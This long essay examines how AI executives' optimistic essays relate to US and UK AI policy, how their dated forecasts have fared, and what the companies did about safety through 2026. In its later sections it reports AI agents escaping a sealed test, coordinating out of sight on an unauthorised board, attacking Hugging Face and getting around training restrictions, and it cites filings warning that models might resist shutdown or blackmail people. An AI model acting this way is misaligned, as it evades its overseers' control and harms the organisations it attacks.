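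*America's AI Action Plan* puts the gravest dangers at the end, with AI's possible role in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on page 22 of 23 and biosecurity on the last page. But its paragraph on biology sets the danger beside the benefit, which Amodei didn't do in *Machines of Loving Grace*. It says that AI has "nearly limitless potential in biology" and could also help people make dangerous pathogens. The plan would require institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and check customers, and the government would enforce this instead of relying on promises.

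Another passage resembles Amodei's essay on interpretability from that April. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of the plan in a database of AI policy, acknowledges that experts often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. It proposes a military research programme on interpretability and control, because unpredictable systems are hard to use where lives are at stake. Many researchers had made the same point before Amodei, so the resemblance is weak evidence that he influenced the plan. Still, of everything he wrote, this essay about danger matches the plan's content most closely.

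The government was more optimistic about jobs than the executives were. Altman had written that whole classes of jobs would go away, and Amodei that society would eventually need a new kind of economy. America's AI Action Plan said that AI would complement Americans' work instead of replacing it. Vance had said in Paris that industry leaders who talk about replacing workers "really miss the point". If officials took their optimism from the essays, they left out the warnings about jobs.

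India held the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. The United States endorsed a non-binding declaration there, but Michael Kratsios, who co-wrote the Action Plan, rejected the idea of governing AI globally. At the same summit, Altman again called for an international body like the one that inspects nuclear sites. Although he was famous for promising abundance, he was asking for more international oversight than the American government would accept.

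### Altman before the Senate

Altman's position had changed considerably since 16 May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that if AI went wrong, it could go quite wrong. He proposed a new agency that would license the development of AI above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He also wanted safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and audits by independent experts.

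On 8 May 2025, Altman appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing on winning the AI race. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman, asked what would happen if America adopted a heavy-handed European approach in which the government had to approve AI in advance. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He accepted some regulation, but wanted light federal rules instead of a different set in every state.

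Altman's positions in 2023 and 2025 are hard to reconcile. Licensing a developer is technically different from approving each product, and Cruz's question invited a strong answer, but an agency that can take away a licence can also stop a release. Neither hearing shows clearly what Altman believed. The senators were worried about harm in 2023 and about China in 2025, and both times he told the committee roughly what its chairman hoped to hear. Listeners have most reason to suspect a reporting bias when a speaker does this.

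His change can't have been only a response to Trump's election. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of very large models to take precautions against catastrophe. It argued that the federal government should make such rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, six days after Altman published *The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI's opposition predated the essay, and Newsom had heard months of lobbying from both sides.

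### What the companies asked for in March 2025

The White House received more than 10,000 responses when it asked for advice on the Action Plan. The responses from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta show what each company wanted when writing for officials instead of the public.

OpenAI wanted relief from the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures, in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. It also asked for the right to train models on copyrighted work, warning that America would lose to China without it. It wanted export rules that would spread American AI among friendly countries. In its submission, OpenAI credited Altman with the idea of the Intelligence Age. Meta also wanted protection from state laws and a clear statement that training on published material is legal. It was especially concerned about open models, which it gave away at the time, and argued against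 restricting their export.

Besides energy and tighter chip controls, Anthropic asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and to build up its ability to test models for national security threats. It did not make the requests about state laws or copyright. This fits its image as the cautious company, though some of its requests would also have hurt Chinese competitors.

| Request | What the Action Plan's authors proposed |
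|---|---|
| Relief from state AI laws (OpenAI, Meta) | Less federal money for states with burdensome rules, but no general ban on state laws |
| Permission to train on copyrighted work (OpenAI, Meta) | No section on the subject |
| Support for open models (Meta) | A section encouraging them, with the choice left to developers |
| Government testing for security risks (Anthropic) | Testing led by CAISI, in partnership with developers |
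| Tighter chip controls (Anthropic) | Better enforcement and new controls on parts for chipmaking machines |
| Faster permits and more power (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Both, as one of the plan's three main parts |

Each company got only part of what it asked for. The chip controls also looked weaker in practice, because that same month the administration moved to let Nvidia resume selling one of its AI chips to China. Officials most fully met the request for energy and construction, on which they needed the least persuading because Trump had already promised to build.

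### Cause, effect or coincidence

The dates rule out some kinds of influence and leave others open.

| Date | Government | Essay |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Republicans promise to repeal Biden's order, and Britain commissions a plan for AI and growth | |
| 23 September 2024 | | *The Intelligence Age* |
| 11 October 2024 | | *Machines of Loving Grace* |
| 5 November 2024 | Trump wins the election | |
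| 20 to 23 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order and signs his own | |
| 9 February 2025 | | *Three Observations* |
| 11 to 14 February 2025 | Vance speaks in Paris, and Britain renames its institute | |
| 3 June 2025 | The United States renames its institute | |
| 10 June 2025 | | *The Gentle Singularity* |
| 23 July 2025 | The Action Plan | |
| 30 July 2025 | | *Personal Superintelligence* |
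| 23 September 2025 | | *Abundant Intelligence* |

The most important decisions predated the essays, although two essays appeared before the election and could in principle have influenced everything that followed it. As early as December 2023, Trump promised to cancel Biden's order. The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise and called for AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". "Human flourishing" then became one of the aims in Trump's order, and the Action Plan used the phrase again. The platform came out two months before Altman's first essay, so the hopeful language in the Action Plan need not have come from the executives.

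Vance's suspicion of safety rules was just as old. At a Senate hearing in July 2024, he worried that large companies were using talk of danger to get regulations that would protect them from competitors. Supporters of deregulation had made the general argument for even longer, so politicians who wanted reasons to regulate less had many sources for them. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance's speech as a vision of "permissionless innovation", the title of a 2014 book. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called the speech a "much-needed paradigm shift".

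Citations also provide no evidence that the essays influenced policy. Trump's order cites no essay, and the introduction to the Action Plan cites that order and Vance's speech. The lack of citations is weak evidence against influence, because officials rarely credit what inspired them. If the promise of abundance did influence Trump, he may have heard it in person rather than through an essay. On 21 January 2025, Altman stood beside him at the White House to announce Stargate, the data-centre project, and predicted that AI would help cure diseases at an unprecedented rate.

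The influence may have run the other way, with executives writing what the new government wanted to read. This explanation fits their testimony and submissions better than their essays. OpenAI began its submission with the aims from Trump's order, and Altman opposed government approval before a committee that also opposed it. But Altman wrote more about alignment in June 2025 than he had before the election, and Zuckerberg became more cautious about open models a week after the White House had encouraged them. They would not have made these changes if they were merely following the government.

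Amodei fits even less well. On the day of Vance's speech, he called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement published by Anthropic. He cited a new report in which nearly 100 experts discussed catastrophic misuse and loss of control, and his own company's evidence that models can deceive their users. More than 16 companies had promised to follow safety plans, but he wanted governments to make them publish the plans and to help measure the risks, using outside evaluators. Euronews (2025) contrasted his criticism with a France that was "open for business". He later said on a podcast, in a passage quoted by Reece (2025), that when people looked back in 2026 and 2027, some of those at the conference would look like fools.

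Anthropic risked little by criticising the summit, and the criticism did not hurt it in Britain, where Kyle announced a partnership with the company when he renamed the institute. But a company that wanted only to please Washington would have kept quiet. Amodei had written the longest of the abundance essays four months earlier, so promising great benefits did not commit him to Vance's view of safety.

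Most of the shift can be explained without the essays. The American election explains the sudden change in the United States, but not the change in Britain, where a centre-left government had commissioned its plan for growth in July 2024, before both the election and the first essay. Slow economic growth gave British ministers their own reason to want AI companies. Rivalry with China also predates the essays. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and DeepSeek's success in January 2025 made the competition look closer. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, summarised the American plan as an effort to keep American supremacy in the race with China. Amodei's entente strategy gave a reason for this contest two years after it had begun.

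The essays and the policies also shared some causes. Models were improving quickly, and companies needed land, power and chips to keep improving them. An executive who wants a data centre and a politician who wants construction jobs have good reasons to describe the future in similar terms, even if neither reads the other. The essays may have given some officials more confidence or better wording, but no document shows that they changed a decision.

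### Rules that went ahead

The shift from safety to opportunity did not reach every government. The European Union's AI Act took effect in stages, and its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, ten days after the Action Plan. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary code on how to comply, and Meta refused. The shift still had some influence in Europe, where the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay many of the act's rules for AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring.

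American states also kept passing AI laws. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Amodei publicly opposed the ban as too blunt, and on 1 July the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. In September, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder successor to the bill he had vetoed. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, much as Amodei had asked in Paris. Anthropic endorsed it. New York passed a similar law. Trump responded in December with an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

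Policymakers in Washington also turned back to safety in 2026. By June, the Trump administration was asking companies to voluntarily submit new models for approval. Altman had called a similar but mandatory policy disastrous thirteen months earlier. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which made the risk of losing control of AI much easier to demonstrate. OpenAI paused some of its training, and Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Some members of Congress went further and proposed banning superintelligence.

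Trump kept the language of opportunity and added some of the language of safety. He signed the voluntary accord on safety controls on the same day in September that he renamed AI. A company can ignore the accord without breaking the law, but California can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation of SB 53.

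## How the essays' dated predictions have fared

Politicians had to decide how far to believe the essays before anyone could know whether they were right. By late November 2026 some of the predicted dates had passed, so readers can begin to check the predictions. An author's record is the one test of credibility that doesn't depend on his motives. If Altman forecasts that machines will make discoveries in 2026 and they do, his forecast is right whether he wrote it to inform people or to please investors.

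A correct forecast is better evidence of foresight if other people doubted it and the author didn't already know the answer. Altman's *Three Observations* predicted that people would mostly spend their time in 2025 as they had in 2024. This was correct, but few people would have doubted it. Altman also knows what OpenAI's unreleased models can do, so his forecasts for the following year may reflect inside knowledge more than foresight. That knowledge is useful to readers, but it helps much less with a forecast for 2035.

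| Claim | Made | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: powerful AI could come as early as 2026 | October 2024 | Not by his full definition, though parts of it have arrived |
| Altman: most jobs will change more slowly than most people think | September 2024 | Plausible so far, but hard to score |
| Altman: the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year | February 2025 | Roughly right, depending on the test |
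| Altman: agents do real cognitive work in 2025 | June 2025 | Right for programming |
| Altman: systems that find novel insights will probably arrive in 2026 | June 2025 | Right in mathematics |
| Altman: robots that do real-world tasks may arrive in 2027 | June 2025 | Still open |
| Zuckerberg: Meta's systems have begun to improve themselves | July 2025 | Meta gave no evidence that outsiders could check |

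### Novel insights in mathematics

The boldest of these short-range forecasts is the one about novel insights in *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025). The evidence that it came true is unusually good, because a computer can check a proof, so no one has to trust the company that announced it.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal system had solved a problem about 90 years old. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed in the equations can become infinite. OpenAI's system proved that the speed can become infinite. The work took 10,000 AI agents and 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). The proof needs an outside force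 to push the fluid, but the official problem allows one, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Three days after the announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each of seven problems, said this one had "apparently been settled".

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of another of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. He released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a small program checks that every step follows from earlier ones.

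The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that they had used several independent checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reported that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. Before announcing the result, Alpöge had asked Amodei whether he could, since Anthropic was about to make news with its stock market debut. The results of the checks don't depend on the company's finances, even if the debut might suggest a motive for the announcement.

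A proof checker confirms only the exact statement typed into it, so people still have to make sure it's the right statement. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code for Navier–Stokes didn't match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs.

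OpenAI's next big claim was more doubtful. On 26 October it said that a model had solved the first half of another Millennium problem by proving the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Five physicists reviewed the proof. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) says that the theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish the claim. The submission then passed stronger tests that the reviewers devised, but it did not properly credit earlier work.

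Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, called the proof a "very important milestone" in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten thought ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem explicitly excludes this kind of existence proof unless it comes with further results. After the physicists released the full material, he wrote in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that he saw few new ideas.

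Woit's complaint raises the question of what Altman meant by an insight. If he meant a new and true result, the Riemann proof alone fulfills his prediction, but if he meant an idea that helps people understand something, it will take longer to tell. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that the proof is too long for any human to check, and Alpöge admits he doesn't yet understand all of its arguments.

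It is also unclear how much help the systems needed. Alpöge steered Claude towards certain lines of attack. OpenAI has released 722 more manuscripts and estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, would treat that claim as unverified until outsiders can use the model and repeat the results. He is questioning how the model found the proofs, so the theorems could be true even if he is right.

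### Powerful AI, property by property

Amodei allowed that powerful AI might come much later than 2026, so its absence at the end of that year wouldn't prove him wrong about the date. His definition of powerful AI is easier to test because he lists six properties.

| Property | Met? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Partly | Outstanding results in mathematics, much weaker evidence in biology, none for "extremely good novels" |
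| Uses every tool a remote worker has, with more skill than the best humans | Partly | Models can use a keyboard, a mouse and the internet, but nobody has shown such skill at every task |
| Works alone for hours, days or weeks | Partly | Hours and some days, with uneven reliability |
| Controls robots and laboratory equipment through a computer | Partly | Software can direct some equipment, but people still do most experiments |
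| Runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Partly | 10,000 agents on one problem, and very fast output in some tasks |
| Copies work separately or together | Yes | Thousands of agents worked on the fluid problem |

The best evidence on the third property comes from METR, a research organisation that times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In January 2026 Amodei cited METR's figure of about four hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May, put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that METR's tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. Sixteen hours is two working days, but a model with that time horizon fails half of such tasks, a rate that a company wouldn't accept from an employee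 for long. Amodei's definition also requires work that lasts weeks.

The second property requires more skill than the best humans have in every task a remote worker does, including giving directions to people. Altman, who spends a huge amount of his time dealing with people, told an interviewer in 2026 that he couldn't imagine handing that over to an AI "anytime soon". He may have been talking more about what people want than about what AI can do, but a remote worker would need to satisfy both.

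In biology, where Amodei promised the most, the evidence is limited. Reuters reported on 23 September that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Claude may have contributed something useful, but it shouldn't get sole credit for the discovery.

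Trials of AI as a laboratory assistant are scarce. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by the research group Active Site, describes one with 153 beginners, some of whom could use AI while the rest had only the internet. About 5% of those with AI and 7% of those without it completed the central series of tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial used models that are now more than a year old and tested beginners instead of experts, so it is weak evidence on whether AI can replace a good biologist.

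Amodei's theory of what limits intelligence partly explains why mathematics came first, since mathematicians don't have to wait for cells to grow. This supports his reasoning, but it is also a reason not to treat the Riemann proof as a sign that cures are close.

In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that powerful AI, by the definition he had used in 2024, could be one to two years away, or considerably further. His earliest date had slipped only slightly, from some time in 2026 to about the start of 2027.

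### Agents, prices and jobs

Altman wrote in June 2025 that the year had already brought agents that could do "real cognitive work", so he was partly describing the present. He was right about programming. Axios reported that AI did 90% of the programming at Anthropic, although Anthropic may not be typical because it makes AI for programmers.

Sam Altman's description of a software agent in *Three Observations* has held up better than his more dramatic passages. He imagined a junior colleague who could eventually handle tasks of up to a couple of days but would need a lot of supervision and be "surprisingly bad" at some things. He gave no date. Fifteen months later, METR measured a task length of 16 hours or more, and performance was uneven in the way he had described.

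His claim about prices is hard to check because it depends on what counts as the same level of AI. He cited a 150-fold drop from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. But OpenAI's launch price for a million input tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads, was $30 for GPT-4 and $5 for GPT-4o. That is a sixfold drop in fourteen months, while his rule would give about fifteenfold. A 150-fold drop fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released in July 2024, but whether that model matches the original GPT-4 depends on the test.

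In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), the research institute Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score fell by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the test. Altman's figure of tenfold a year is near the bottom of that range, so he may have been too cautious, though the fastest falls covered short periods. According to the newsletter The AI Corner, he has since put the drop over two years at a hundredfold, which restates his rule and is not a new measurement.

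A company's AI bill may not shrink as AI gets cheaper, because a company that once asked a chatbot one question may now run thousands of agents for days, as OpenAI did with the fluid problem.

Altman has predicted both slow and fast changes to jobs. *The Intelligence Age* predicted slow change, but Schneid (2026), in *Sam Altman Says AI 'Jobs Apocalypse' He Once Predicted Probably Won't Happen*, collects other remarks, including that AI would "probably replace most of the jobs people do today" and that entire categories would be "totally, totally gone". In May 2026 he said he was "delighted to be wrong". eWeek's *Sam Altman Pushes Back on AI ‘Jobs Apocalypse’ Predictions* reported that he told an audience he didn't expect the "jobs apocalypse" that some AI companies talk about. Because Altman made both forecasts, he shouldn't get full credit for the one that does better.

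So far, the data fit the slower forecast for most workers and the faster one for some. In an August 2026 update to their *Canaries* study, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement, but they did find that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Other causes could contribute to this gap, but it fits Amodei's warning about entry-level work better than Altman's remark about lamplighters. Amodei forecast far greater losses, however, and his forecast runs to 2030.

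### Claims that are too vague to fail

A forecast is useful as a test only if events could prove it wrong by some date. Altman's prediction that jobs will change "more slowly than most people think" fails this requirement because he didn't say how fast most people thought they would change. He also wrote that robots "may" arrive in 2027, so he won't be wrong even if they don't. OpenAI (2025) was more candid in a paper on jobs, saying it couldn't predict "X jobs by Y date".

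Zuckerberg's claim about the present is just as hard to test. In Meta's text of his letter, he says the company's AI systems are improving themselves and calls the improvement "slow for now, but undeniable". He names no system, so the claim could cover anything from a program that tunes its own settings to one that designs its successor. AI clearly helps people build AI at other companies, but that doesn't confirm what he saw at Meta.

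Altman also claimed that the takeoff had started. In July 2026 he went further, telling a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Fortune, 2026). An article from the University of Sydney disputed this, using the writer Vernor Vinge's 1993 definition of the singularity, in which machines exceed human intelligence and improve themselves so quickly that people can no longer predict or control what happens. Altman's July claim was wrong by that definition. His own description of a singularity that "happens bit by bit" is loose enough to fit almost any year since the invention of the computer.

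### Capability without the cures

The successes above all concern AI's capabilities, not the benefits to people that the essays mainly promise. The Riemann proof has not made anyone healthier, and even Witten, who admired the Yang–Mills result, doubted that it would change how physicists work.

Amodei predicted that the cures, economic growth and longer lives would come in the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives, so nobody can check these predictions yet. In October 2024 he wrote that, on an aggressive timeline, his list of medical advances might be complete in 7 to 12 years, or between late 2031 and late 2036. Because this deadline depends on when powerful AI arrives, it could move later or never come. A patient therefore can't use the record so far to judge whether to expect a treatment by 2035. She can conclude that Amodei and Altman were better informed about AI's progress in mathematics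 and programming than many of their critics expected, but that is little evidence of how well they judge medicine, where neither has yet had a major forecast come due.

### How the warnings have fared

The essays also contain a few warnings, but events in 2026 went beyond them. The July break-in at Hugging Face began when two OpenAI models escaped from a sealed environment during a cybersecurity test and reached the internet. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which showed that Amodei's sixth property, the ability of copies to work together, also applied to work nobody wanted.

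The abundance essays gave readers little reason to expect this. Amodei had mentioned loss of control only in a parenthesis. Altman's warning about a small misalignment better describes a chatbot that gives everyone slightly bad advice than an attack by many agents on one target. His 2015 posts, in which he recommended keeping advanced systems off the internet, would have prepared readers better.

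The attack doesn't confirm the worst forecasts either. It happened during a test of hacking ability, and METR thought the agents broke into the company mainly to find out how the test was scored. That is far from trying to replace humanity, but the agents did ignore the limits their developers had set.

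## What the companies did, compared with what the essays said

The attack on Hugging Face tested the companies' conduct as well as their leaders' forecasts. Unlike writing about danger, holding back a new model costs a company money.

Unlike cheap talk, a costly signal can show what a company believes, but an expensive act proves little if the company earns the cost back in reputation. Suppose a six-week delay costs a company $2 billion in sales and brings publicity worth $1 billion. A company that sees no danger would lose $1 billion by delaying, so it doesn't delay. A company that values the extra safety at $3 billion would come out $2 billion ahead, so it delays, and an outsider can tell the two apart. If the publicity were worth $3 billion, both companies would delay and the outsider couldn't tell which one saw a danger.

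### Essays and money

Critics who call the essays marketing usually cite their publication dates. The table lists each essay with the announcement of new funding, revenue or earnings closest to it in date.

| Essay | Date | Nearest event | When the essay appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Intelligence Age* | 23 September 2024 | OpenAI closes a $6.6 billion round, 2 October | 9 days before |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | 11 October 2024 | Amazon puts another $4 billion into Anthropic, 22 November | 42 days before |
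| *Three Observations* | 9 February 2025 | OpenAI and partners announce Stargate, 21 January | 19 days after |
| *The Gentle Singularity* | 10 June 2025 | OpenAI reports revenue of $10 billion a year, 9 June | 1 day after |
| *Personal Superintelligence* | 30 July 2025 | Meta's quarterly earnings call | Hours before |
| *Abundant Intelligence* | 23 September 2025 | Nvidia plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, 22 September | 1 day after |

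Most of these gaps could easily be due to chance. Anthropic announced new funding at least three times between November 2024 and September 2025. If a company announces funding three times a year, and a critic counts anything within 30 days on either side as close, then 183 days a year count as close, and an essay published on a random day has a 50% chance of looking suspicious.

Critics can also choose which events to count. If they leave out the revenue figure, the closest new funding to *The Gentle Singularity* is an $8.3 billion instalment 52 days later. A group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI the day after *Three Observations* was published, but Altman didn't want the offer and can't have timed the essay for it.

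Zuckerberg's date is less likely to be a coincidence. Meta holds four earnings calls a year, so a random day has about a 1% chance of falling on one. He probably chose the day deliberately, though a chief executive who is about to defend enormous spending has an honest reason to explain what it's for. Altman promised news about partners and financing in *Abundant Intelligence*, so its date adds little to what the essay already disclosed.

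Amodei also published his warnings close to financing events. His second essay calling for a slowdown appeared on 30 November 2026, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The company had raised $81.3 billion, a record for a stock market listing, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The shares rose about 7% that morning, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post hostile to Amodei, concedes that index funds had to buy the stock that day.

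### What investors and a court have seen

A company's statements to investors are better evidence than dates, because investors can sue if it misleads them. On 26 October Anthropic published its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. According to CBS News, 93 of the filing's 335 pages list risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic warned that its models might resist shutdown or blackmail people. It also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

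These warnings are weaker evidence of Amodei's beliefs than they seem. Shareholders may sue a company for leaving out a risk, but they rarely sue over a listed risk that never happened. Lawyers would therefore recommend a long list whatever Amodei thought.

According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's business plan depends on AI that builds better AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals without such AI. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had written that this process "must be pursued very carefully, if at all", but the company could not follow its plan without pursuing it.

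Mowshowitz also found that, in the document written to sell its shares, Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. This counts against the idea that Amodei warns about existential risk to attract investors. If the warnings had that effect, he would have had reason to feature them in that document, but he gave the subject more room in his public essays.

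Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI has made some private emails public. In May 2015 Altman told Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. He had published his two frightening blog posts earlier that year, so he was saying much the same in private as in public. In 2017 Sutskever asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and complained that his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. The emails predate the essays by at least seven years, so they can't show why Altman wrote the essays. But even a close colleague couldn't work out his motives, so readers are unlikely to be able to work them out from four short essays.

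### Promises about safety

All three companies made safety promises before or during the period of the essays, and all three later changed course.

| Company | Promise | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023: a Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control superintelligence | May 2024: dissolves the team | To spread the work across its research groups |
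| Anthropic | September 2023: a Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models | February 2026: drops the pledge to pause | A pause by one company would let the least careful developers set the pace |
| Meta | July 2024: open release as the way to make AI safe and widely shared | July 2025: says it will be careful about what it opens. April 2026: releases its new model, Muse Spark, closed | Superintelligence raises new safety concerns |

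OpenAI promised the Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. The amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's computing power tripled each year, the team's share would fall to about 2% of the total after two years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, reported from unnamed sources that the team never received the promised amount. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Thirteen months later, he made solving alignment the first step of his plan in *The Gentle Singularity*.

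Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause a month after Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*. Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company's argument is reasonable, since a careful developer that falls far behind may lose its influence over the others. But a promise to stop is most useful when stopping would hurt the company's competitive position, and Anthropic removed the promise for those cases.

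*Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) gives a commercial reason for closing models: rivals can copy and adapt open ones. Meta also published a safety framework in February 2025, in which it promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack if it couldn't reduce the danger.

Because of the word "uniquely", a model that does no more harm than a rival's wouldn't qualify. OpenAI added a similar exception in April 2025, saying that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Each company has thus indicated that its caution depends partly on what its rivals do, but none of the six abundance essays mentions this.

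### The slowdown of 2026

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. On 20 September another agent got around a block on internet access during training, and OpenAI paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits. Reuters reported this in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

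In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, and in August it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It also raised its risk rating for its AI from "very low" to "low", according to NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI*.

Then, on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

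Amodei thought the calls in 2023 for a pause made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. He wrote that studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn much more from them in an extra year or two.

His plan has three steps:

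1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, and find ways to check that everyone complies.

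Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reported that the evaluators would get desks, badges and company laptops. This access reduces Anthropic's secrecy somewhat but doesn't slow the company down.

Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised the same access at OpenAI. He also said listing OpenAI's shares in 2026 would be "ill-advised" given safety concerns. That may have been a real sacrifice, though a private company can still raise money from private investors. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the "right path forward", according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, and connected it to his own proposal for a body to test models before release.

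Zuckerberg was the exception. He suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). His argument has some merit, because if a company can delay a dangerous model on its own, Amodei and Altman don't need to wait for everyone else. It is weaker for self-improving AI, where a careless rival may pull far ahead of a company that waits.

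At the end of September all three companies signed the White House Accord, which calls for internal controls and an outside auditor. Anthropic kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay and two more models ten days before its shares began trading. On 5 November ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that the company was developing AI twice as fast as the year before.

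On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still called a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but proposed laws that would include speed limits. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks. The company will also wait 14 days after training each leading model before using it for research that makes future models more capable. He wants Congress to make all leading developers wait 60 to 90 days.

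A few hours later, Altman and Brockman published their own essay. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, they proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and those limits could change over time.

### Which acts were costly

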